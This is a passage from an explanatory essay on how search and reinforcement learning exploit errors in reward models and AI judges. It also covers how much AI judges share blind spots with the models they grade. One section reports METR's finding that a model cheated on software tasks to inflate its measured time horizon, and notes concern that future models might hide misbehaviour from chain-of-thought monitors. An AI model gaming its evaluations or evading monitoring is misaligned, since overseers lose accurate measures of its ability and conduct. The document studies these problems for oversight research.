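| Generator and task | Best-of-n | Beam search | Beam search with similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 87.3, then 88.4 | 87.4, then 87.5 | 88.9, then 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 75.2, then 76.8 | 72.4, then 76.6 | 76.8, then 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.3, then 89.6 | 88.9, then 91.4 | 89.8, then 91.2 |
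| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 63.4, then 65.8 | 63.2, then 66.4 | 63.8, then 70.2 |

In the same comparison on two sets of 30 competition problems, plain beam search beat best-of-n in five of the sixteen combinations of generator, task and budget, tied in two and lost in nine. It won only one of the eight comparisons with 16 answers but four of the eight with 64, and the larger budget raised its accuracy in every case. This counts against the explanation that beam search lost because directed search runs into more of the PRM's errors, since more search should then have lowered its accuracy.

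The similarity penalty gave the best result or tied for it in 14 of the 16 combinations. Joo and Klabjan report average improvements of 17 to 35 percent over plain beam search, but these are relative figures, and the competition problems inflate them. For example, a rise from 8.9 to 16.7 percent on 30 problems is an 88 percent improvement. On MATH-500 the gains were 0.6 to 4.4 points. When Joo and Klabjan added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the PRM's scores on 100 problems, plain beam search lost 12.7 percent of its accuracy, and the penalized version lost 1.4 percent.

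Earlier results are mixed as well. Joo and Klabjan cite Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), who found that PRM-guided tree search can do worse than best-of-n, and that the gap widens with deeper search and on unfamiliar problems. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, found that the best way to use extra computation depends on how difficult a problem is for the generator. They sorted maths problems into five difficulty levels and chose the search method and its settings for each level. At some budgets, this nearly beat best-of-n with a quarter of the computation. On the hardest problems, extra computation helped very little.

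Undirected search can also find an evaluator's flaws. They trained their first PRM on a public set of human labels for GPT-4's solutions, and even best-of-n exploited it easily when the solutions came from their own generator, PaLM 2. They suspected that the two models' solutions were too different. They trained the replacement on PaLM 2's own attempts, completing each partial solution many times to estimate how often it led to a right answer.

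In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) report the clearest case of harm from a wider beam. They trained a language model to summarize online posts with direct preference optimization, a method that adjusts the generator on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained generator's own probabilities act as a learned reward, so a beam search for the most probable summary is a search for the highest reward. With GPT-4 as the judge, the share of summaries that beat the reference rose by 10 to 15 percent when the search kept five beams instead of one. With more beams, the summaries became far longer and that share fell, even though GPT-4 is known to favour long answers and the added length alone would have raised their ratings.

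This study and the perplexity runs both scored candidates using the generator's own probabilities. When a separately trained PRM guided the search, there was no comparable decline as the searches got larger.

### How reinforcement learning moves the generator

Beam search starts afresh with every customer message. Reinforcement learning stores the effect of past scores in the generator's parameters, by repeating four steps:

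1. The generator writes several replies to each of a batch of messages.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The training program changes the generator's parameters so that replies with above-average scores become more probable and those with below-average scores less so.
4. The changed generator writes the next batch.

Suppose a tenth of the refund replies promise payment within three days, and each of these scores one point more than the others. A simple version of the third step multiplies every reply's probability by

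1 + 0.5 × (its score − the average score).

The share of replies with the promise rises to 14.5 percent after one round, 51 percent after five and 95 percent after ten. Real training programs change parameters that all replies share, so they can't set the probability of each reply separately, and a change made for one message affects the replies to others.

### The same reward models under reinforcement learning

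In the experiments that produced the best-of-n law, Gao and colleagues also trained generators on the same proxy reward models by reinforcement learning. Here the gold score fits a different formula,

R = d(α − β log d),

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. The slope, α − β − β log d, is zero at the peak. The gain falls back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times as many nats. For best-of-n the figure is four times as many. The table shows the gain implied by each formula as a share of its maximum.

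| KL, as a multiple of the KL at the method's own peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0 | 61% |
| 7.4 | below 0 | 0 |

The peak for reinforcement learning also comes at a much higher KL. Reinforcement learning, the directed method, therefore improves and degrades the generator more slowly per nat. We would expect the opposite if direction itself made search more dangerous.

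But KL is a poor measure for this comparison. Training changes the output in many ways that don't affect the score. If only a tenth of the nats go into changes that raise a normally distributed score, the score rises by at most 32 percent of the maximum possible with the same number of nats. Conversely, as Gao and colleagues point out, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly while adding little KL. They advise against using KL to compare optimization methods.

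When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to training, the proxy score reached at a given KL rose, but the gold score there did not measurably change. The penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping training sooner would have. At the same KL, the proxy score therefore overstated quality by more with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

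The methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Later it overtook best-of-n and peaked at a higher gold score. One possible reason for the early difference is that training must find habits that raise scores across many messages, while best-of-n can choose the highest-scoring reply to each one.

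These findings count against the simple claim that directed search is worse. The first three premises of the argument for it plausibly hold here, since the reward models' errors depended on features that the scores revealed and that training could change. The fourth premise was that directed search adds less true value for each point of error than selection among independent drafts does, or reduces true value. In these experiments, that held early in training but not around the peak. A developer who stopped each method at its best point would have got a better generator from reinforcement learning.

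Reinforcement learning compares less favourably at the end of the search, because it tends to go further than best-of-n. With best-of-n, each additional nat of KL requires many more draws for every message, so the computation needed usually limits the search. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, and without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A developer who watches only the proxy score has no signal to stop when the gold score starts to fall.

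Retraining the reward model during the process, on fresh comparisons of the generator's latest replies, can extend the useful range. If the formula holds in every stage and the distances d add up, splitting the same total distance into k stages adds βd log k to the gold gain. At the distance where a single reward model's gold score would have peaked, four stages would give 2.4 times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues calculated this result rather than testing it experimentally, and they note that the calculation must break down when the stages become too short. Under the same assumptions, retraining does not reduce the part of the error that comes from ordinary selection on a noisy score.

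Gao and colleagues did not think the generators in these experiments could actively manipulate the reward model, and they warn that their laws may not hold for systems that can.

### Why the most accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning also depend on different properties of an evaluator. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly will always select the best reply in the pool.

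Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. In the training example, replies with the promise scored one point more than the rest and made up half of the output after five rounds. If the difference were a thousandth of a point, the same change would take about 4,400 rounds. Rescaling the scores would solve this unless the reward model also gives a few rare replies extreme scores, which would keep the likely replies' scores close together.

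Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem. The quantity that matters is the variance of the scores among replies that the generator is likely to write. They prove that the time training needs to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least of the order of

(variance of the scores)^(−1/3).

A variance 1,000 times smaller thus makes this minimum time ten times longer, even if the ranking is perfect.

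They also prove, for a simplified generator in which every reply has its own adjustable probability, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of replies wrongly. With 1,000 possible replies, the inaccurate model may rank as few as 0.2 percent of the pairs correctly. Any one reply appears in that share of the pairs, so those correct rankings could be enough to place a single excellent reply clearly above the others. In experiments with generators of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward. The best choice of reward also varied with the generator, because a reward model can spread its scores widely over one generator's likely replies but bunch them together for another's.

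This matters for the second premise, that the scores can be used to find ways to raise the error. Suppose the firm's grader gives a large bonus for the three-day promise but scores helpful replies only slightly higher than unhelpful ones. Best-of-n would pick the most helpful of the drafts that contain the promise. Reinforcement learning would make the promise common in the output long before it made replies much more helpful. Counting how many pairs the grader ranks correctly wouldn't detect this problem, because the count ignores the size of the score differences.

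### Cheating in a test of a recent system

The generators in these studies were small by current standards. A recent measurement indicates how far a score can diverge from the ability it is meant to measure in a much more capable system. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes in 50% of attempts.

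On some tasks, the model scored higher by breaking the rules instead of solving the problem as intended. METR calls this cheating and detected it at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
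| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and it is the result an automatic scorer would have produced if it had accepted the cheating. This error would be systematic, so repeating the test would not have exposed it.

METR tested a finished model and did not compare training methods, so these figures do not show that reinforcement learning caused the cheating or that a method like best-of-n would have led to less of it. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

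METR was partly reassured by how easy the misbehaviour was to see. It credits OpenAI with monitoring its models closely and not training them against their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Such training could turn the monitor into one more evaluator whose errors the search can find. METR says it could become more concerned if future models show much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to evade detection.

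## Shared blind spots, and other correlations that are confused with them

Training on an evaluator's scores can teach a generator which mistakes raise the score. A generator may also make those mistakes from the start, for example because it learned from largely the same text as the evaluator. A shared blind spot is a kind of mistake that the generator tends to make and the evaluator tends to pass.

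People often call a shared blind spot a case of "correlated errors", but they also use that phrase for two other situations. In one, all the candidates share an error, which can make the firm's choice of refund reply better. In the other, several judges share an error, which makes a panel of judges less useful than it looks.

### An error that all the candidates share

If the 50 messages the firm uses to score its refund drafts are unusually easy to answer, every draft's score is too high by about the same amount. The ranking doesn't change, just as it didn't with the grader that added two points to every draft.

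For a given total error, the choice improves as more of the error is common to all the drafts. In the baseline example, where true value and error each had a variance of 1, the winner's expected true value and excess were both 2.29. If half of the error variance is common to all the drafts, scores differ only because of true value, with a variance of 1, and draft-specific error, with a variance of 0.5. The winner's expected lead over the average score is then 3.24 × √1.5, or 3.97. Two thirds of that lead, or 2.65, is true value, and the other 1.32 is excess. In Smith and Winkler's example with three equal options, the same change would reduce the excess from 0.85 to 0.60.

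The common error averages zero here, but in any one batch it typically moves all the scores up or down by about 0.7. The firm can't detect this by comparing the drafts, so it has to score the winner on new messages.

Correlation between the true values has the opposite effect. If half the variance in true value is common to all the drafts, perhaps because they all rely on the same understanding of the refund policy, and the errors are again independent, the figures swap, so the winner is only 1.32 better than the average draft and the excess is 2.65.

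### An error that several judges share

The firm could also ask several AI judges to score each draft and average their scores. Suppose every judge's error has the same variance, and the errors of any two judges on the same draft have a correlation of ρ. The average of k judges then has an error variance of (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of a single judge. For independent judges it would be 1/k, so the panel is worth only

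k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and no number of extra judges can bring the panel above 1/ρ, or 2. With a correlation of 0.1, nine judges are worth 5.

This kind of shared error does affect the ranking, because it differs from draft to draft. If all nine judges overrate early payment dates, drafts that promise early payment gain an advantage over the others, no matter how many judges the firm consults.

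Voting has the same weakness. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied computers that run several separately written programs and use the majority's answer. In one of their examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five of them would push the majority's failure rate below one in a billion. Eckhardt and Lee assumed instead that a few inputs are harder than the rest, though even the hardest causes only a tenth of programs to fail. Under that assumption, getting below one in a billion would take 17 programs.

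Adding voters makes a majority vote more likely to fail on any input that most programs get wrong. If a program picked at random has a 60 percent chance of failing on an input, a majority vote of 21 such programs has an 83 percent chance.

### Mistakes that the generator makes and the judge passes

A shared blind spot puts overrated drafts into the pool before any selection takes place. Take a pass-or-fail judge like the verifiers discussed earlier, but one that also rejects some right drafts. Let g be the share of drafts that are right, a the share of right drafts that the judge passes, and b the share of wrong drafts that it passes. Then

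share of accepted drafts that are right = g × a / (g × a + (1 − g) × b).

Suppose 70 percent of drafts are right and the judge passes 95 percent of those. Out of 1,000 drafts, it passes 665 right ones. If it also passes 10 percent of the 300 wrong drafts, it accepts 30 wrong ones, and about 96 percent of the accepted drafts are right. If it passes 60 percent of the wrong drafts, it accepts 180 of them, and the share falls to about 79 percent.

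The same judge can have both figures. It might catch every mistake except the promise of payment within three days, which it always passes. If that promise accounts for 10 percent of one generator's wrong drafts and 60 percent of another's, b is 10 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second, even if the two generators are right equally often. Testing a judge on one generator's mistakes may therefore badly mislead a firm that then uses it on another's.

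As with those verifiers, drawing more drafts from the same generator does not raise the share. It only increases the chance that at least one draft passes, which here is already 99.6 percent after three drafts.

Grading the accepted drafts again would help if the judge's verdicts on wrong drafts were random. A second round would then reduce the 180 wrong drafts to 108, and 85 percent of the remaining drafts would be right. But a judge that always misses the three-day promise will pass all 180 again. If its rejections of right drafts are random, the extra rounds lower the share of drafts that are right. After ten rounds, 419 right drafts and all 180 wrong ones remain, so 70 percent are right, the same as with no judge.

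Withholding scores or stopping early can limit the damage in a directed search, but neither helps if the generator makes the promise in most of its wrong drafts before the judge grades any. A limit on KL divergence wouldn't help either, because choosing among the drafts that pass moves the output by at most 0.17 nats.

The two problems can also reinforce each other. A generator that already makes the promise in half of its replies starts at the rate that the generator in the earlier training example reached after five rounds.

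### When a higher score means a worse draft

The baseline formula for numerical scores assumed that true value and error were independent. If they have a covariance of C, the covariance of true value with the score is Var(value) + C, and the variance of the score gains a term of 2C. The slope of true value on score becomes

(Var(value) + C) / (Var(value) + Var(error) + 2C).

The table shows the results when the firm picks the best of 1,000 drafts. Value and error are normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 4 respectively.

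| C | Slope | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| −1 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 |
| −1.5 | −0.25 | 4.6 | −1.1 | 5.7 |

In the middle row, the winner is no better than an average draft. In the bottom row it is worse, so the firm would do better to pick at random. Yet the excess of the winner's score over its value is nearly the same in every row, so it doesn't tell the firm whether selection helped.

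A single feature can produce the bottom row. Suppose half of the drafts promise payment within three days, the promise lowers a draft's true value by 2 and raises the error in its score by 3, and the drafts are otherwise equally good. A feature that appears in a share p of the drafts adds p(1 − p) times the product of its two effects to the covariance, C. Here that is 0.25 × (−2) × 3 = −1.5. Drafts with the promise are worth two points less than the others but score one point more on average. If the promise raised the error by only 2, C would be −1 and the average scores would be equal.

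The frequency of the mistake matters as much as the size of the misjudgment. If only 1 percent of the drafts contained the promise, its contribution to C would be −0.06. The promise could still do harm, because the slope describes the whole pool, and a rare, heavily overrated mistake may appear among the top few scores.

C can be negative without a shared blind spot. A grader that adds only half a point for each extra point of true value has a C of −0.5 × Var(value) because it uses a narrower scale, and its ranking may still be excellent. In this model, selection becomes harmful only when C falls below −Var(value), which means that the score goes down on average as true value goes up.

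### Separately written programs that fail together

People might hope to avoid a shared blind spot by using a generator and a judge built by different people. Software engineers relied on a similar hope in N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes a vote. Extra versions used to be expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions now that language models can write them cheaply.

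Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they trusted.

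The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. The counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random had a 1.8 percent chance of failing on the same input, about 26 times the average failure rate.

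About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

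Voting still helped a great deal. By Knight and Leveson's figures, a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only one or two. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) stress this benefit but add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

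Some engineers had also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating agreement as proof that both were right. Each program is then the other's evaluator, and the test misses any input on which both give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson's trusted program has a similar limit, since they would not have noticed a mistake present in all 28 programs. They considered such a mistake very unlikely, and it would only have strengthened their conclusion.

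### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the student programmers had worked casually, the testing had been inadequate, and the task was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment, the programmers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

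In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates were published. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and the students had already tested their programs themselves. The UCLA programs were also short by industrial standards, and their 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's specification did.

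Knight and Leveson's most important answer to their critics is that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently. A vote fails when programs fail on the same input, and faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs can cause that. Knight and Leveson could find no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities did test for it and also rejected it. One of the critics had taken part in that study.

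Knight and Leveson are less convincing on whether the result carries over to professional programmers, about whom they had almost no data. They suspected that students' mistakes would be more varied than professionals', so that the experiment would underestimate the correlation between professionals' mistakes, but this was a guess. Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a post to a system safety mailing list, compares the problem to one in psychology, where critics complain that too many studies rely on American undergraduates. Knight and Leveson claimed only to have rejected independence for one task.

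In their reply, Knight and Leveson also doubt that more testing would solve the problem. Shimeall and Leveson had studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind the joint failures. Knight and Leveson's explanation is that the people who write the tests probably make the same mistakes as the programmers. If so, the evaluator shares the generator's blind spot even though nobody has adapted either to the other.

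### How shared difficulty creates a shared blind spot

Eckhardt and Lee explain how programs can fail together even if their authors have no contact. Let θ be the share of all potential programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Two programmers who work separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + Var(θ),

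because the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance. The first term is what independence would predict. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which 99 percent of inputs are easy enough for every program to handle. A random program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034 percent of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.37 percent, so when one fails, the other also fails 64 percent of the time.

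The model treats both programs as products of the same process. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends it to programs written by deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance of the two patterns then replaces the variance in the formula. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

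A generator and a judge can be treated as two such methods, which fail together when the generator writes a wrong reply and the judge passes it. Suppose a fifth of refund messages are hard, perhaps because the customer paid partly with a voucher. The generator answers 90 percent of hard messages and 15 percent of easy ones wrongly, or 30 percent overall. The judge passes 80 percent of the wrong replies to hard messages and 10 percent of the wrong replies to easy ones.

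If the firm tests the judge on wrong replies spread evenly over all its messages, the judge passes 24 percent of them. But 60 percent of the generator's wrong replies answer hard messages, so in use the judge passes 52 percent. If it also passes 95 percent of right replies, 81 percent of the accepted replies are right, compared with the 90 percent the firm would have expected from its test. Making the judge perfect on easy messages would only reduce the share of wrong replies it passes from 52 percent to 48 percent, because nearly all the wrong replies it passes answer hard messages.

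## How often AI judges miss the mistakes of AI generators

Researchers can't work out from theory how much a generator's mistakes overlap with the ones its judge misses, so they have measured the overlap, mostly on questions with an answer key. Some studies compare two models' answers to the same questions, and some compare several judges with each other. Only comparing a judge with the model it grades measures a shared blind spot directly, but the other comparisons indicate how likely one is.

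### Two models, one wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions, one from the company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and one from Stanford's Helm project (71 models and 14,042 questions). Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer.

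On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair of models chose the same wrong option on 60 percent of the questions both got wrong. Models picking wrong options at random would agree on a third. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42 percent and the random rate 13 percent. But wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so even two people who had never met would tend to agree more often than the random rate, because they would be drawn to the same popular misconceptions.

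The table shows what predicts agreement on errors, in percentage points, according to Kim and colleagues' regressions.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models of average accuracy from different companies | 40 | 60 |
| Added if both come from the same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 | not available |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate | 5.0 | 13.5 |

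On Helm, accuracy affects the overlap between two models' errors about six times as much as a common maker does, so a firm that buys its judge and generator from different companies removes only a small part of that overlap. Two Helm models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

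They then used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge, which counted another model's answer as right if it matched its own. The resulting mistake in the other model's measured accuracy is

P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(the model is right and the judge is wrong).

Suppose a judge answers 80 percent of questions correctly and marks a model's answer correct when it matches its own. Suppose also that the judge and the model give the same answer on 60 percent of the questions both get wrong. A weaker model is right on 60 percent of questions, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 20 percent of questions and their answers match on 12 percent, so the judge measures the weaker model's accuracy as 72 percent. A stronger model is right on 90 percent, including every question the judge gets right. It gains 6 points from matching errors but loses 10 on questions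 where only the judge is wrong, so its measured accuracy is 86 percent, which is 14 points above the weaker model's when the real difference is 30.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern throughout the Helm data. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own provider, and underrated stronger ones. In the example, the judge accepts 30 percent of the weaker model's wrong answers, so 83 percent of the answers it accepts are right.

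### Similarity beyond chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a single number for how alike two models are, whatever their accuracy. An older measure, error consistency, compares how often two models are right or wrong together with how often that would happen by chance. But it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their replacement is called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

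CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option when each samples its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is that probability for two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

For example, two models that are each 80 percent accurate on four-option questions would by chance both be right 64 percent of the time and give the same wrong answer 1.3 percent of the time, for a total agreement of 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent of questions, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Two models that are each 95 percent accurate would agree on 90.3 percent of questions by chance, so that much agreement would give them a CAPA of zero.

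Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the judges, marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 percent against 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

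Across all nine judges, a model's similarity to a judge had an average correlation of 0.84 with the share of its answers that the judge passed. Part of this reflects quality, because better models tend to resemble good judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all remained statistically significant. The control is imperfect because it uses accuracy on the multiple-choice version, while the judges graded free text. Goel and colleagues also note that a correlation doesn't establish cause. Showing cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

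### Whether more capable models fail more alike

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's average similarity to models from other developers in its group. More accurate models were more alike. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Kim and colleagues' regressions show a similar trend.

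Faulty answer keys could produce some of the measured rise in error similarity as models become more accurate. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 percent of four-option questions, every model answers those questions correctly, and all other errors are independent. Two models that score 60 percent would then give the same answer on 45 percent of the questions they are both marked wrong on, and have a CAPA of 0.06. For two models that score 90 percent, those figures would be 90 percent and 0.29. As models make fewer real mistakes, the key's mistakes account for a larger share of their marked errors, so the models look more alike even though their real mistakes are still unrelated.

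More recent studies show that strong models still fail on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in a harder set, or about 3 percent of each. The average correlation between pairs of models, the usual summary statistic, predicted far fewer joint failures. The gap remained even when the pool had only one model from each provider.

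*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. This is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it seems, because if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. For example, if two people forecast coin tosses by starting from 50 percent and adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, though they share no misconception.

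The recent evidence supports a high level of overlap in 2026, but it doesn't show whether similarity is still increasing, because neither study applies the same measure to older and newer models.

### How nine judges come to two votes

A firm might hope that a panel of judges from different companies would avoid the blind spots that a single judge shares with the generator. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

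The effective number of votes comes from the earlier formula for judges that share an error. For each judge, Kohli wrote down a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. He calculated the correlation between these lists for all 36 pairs of judges, which averaged 0.391. Nine judges are then worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. With that correlation, no number of further judges could raise the figure above 2.6.

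The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of items, and its best member on 71.8 percent. On two similar sets of items, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Finding the best member requires an answer key, which a firm might not have. Kohli also tried more elaborate ways of combining the votes, with little success. The judges were no more independent when choosing the better of two replies, a task closer to the firm's. On that task, nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

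All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent. Judges with the same error rates but independent errors would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The nine gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51, and 9 percent of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

The effective number of votes can make such joint failures look much rarer than they are. Suppose 15 judges each have an error rate of 10 percent, are all wrong on the same 3 percent of items, and otherwise err independently. The average correlation between their errors is only 0.28, and the formula counts them as 3.1 independent votes. Three independent judges with the same error rate would all be wrong on 0.1 percent of items, one thirtieth of the actual rate. The correlation is averaged over pairs of judges, so it mostly reflects ordinary errors rather than the items that the whole panel gets wrong.

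Many of these items were probably ambiguous. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third on which people disagreed most and only five from the third on which they disagreed least. Every judge was wrong on about 1.5 percent of the clearest items. Kohli also simulated a panel of judges that voted independently within each of three difficulty levels. The simulated panel reached about 94 percent accuracy, so difficulty of this kind explained only 7 percent of the real panel's shortfall. But he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and an item can be easy for people and hard for language models.

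Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same tasks. The comparison with models favours people because their most common label counts as the right answer, so unlike the models, they can never all be wrong together.

Using judges from different companies made little difference. The correlation between judges from the same family was only 0.05 higher than between judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, including Claude and Gemini at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, slightly less than the full panel.

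### Two kinds of judge, the same errors

A judge built differently might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary AI judges with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only a probability for each permitted verdict, without an explanation. All the judges graded the same essays, chat replies and other texts against written criteria, 5,003 verdicts in all, and Rao and Callison-Burch compared the results with human labels.

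Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts and checked what three ordinary judges had decided in the same cases. The ordinary judges repeated Jev's wrong verdict 242 times out of 252, or 96.0 percent, and the Decider's 218 times, or 86.5 percent. To estimate the rate expected if errors were independent, they counted how often each judge gave that verdict on other texts with the same criterion and human label. That rate was about half in both comparisons.

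However, the most confident errors are a biased sample, because choosing them also selects for faulty or disputed labels. When a human label is wrong, good judges will all confidently contradict it. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were in cases where the raters had disagreed. But the pattern does not depend entirely on this selection. Across all of Jev's errors on these seven sets, the ordinary judges repeated its verdict 9 to 34 points more often than would be expected if they erred independently.

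The overlap also limits what a firm can gain from using both kinds of judge. In a cascade, a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. The cascade can avoid the expensive judge's errors only where the cheap judge is confident and right. With the three ordinary judges as the second stage, no cascade that began with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold.

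More expensive judges from the same three companies repeated 94.8 percent of Jev's confident errors and 79.8 percent of the Decider's. These rates are slightly lower than the cheaper judges' rates. That is only weak evidence against the idea that overlap grows with capability, because two of the three expensive models were older than their cheaper counterparts.

### A model that judges its own revisions

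The studies so far mostly compare models that answer the same questions or grade the same texts. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examines whether a model that fails to correct a mistake then notices that the mistake is still there.

One study took replies by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts and had another model plant a fault in each. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts was changed to delete every account. Two models then revised the faulty replies, once with a simulated user's message explaining the fix and once without it. Without the message, Gemini-3-Flash corrected 86.3 percent of the faults and the much smaller Qwen3-8B corrected 42.7 percent.

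The informative cases are those where only the revision made with feedback removed the fault. A judge comparing the two revisions should always choose that one. The table shows how often it did, counting ties as errors.

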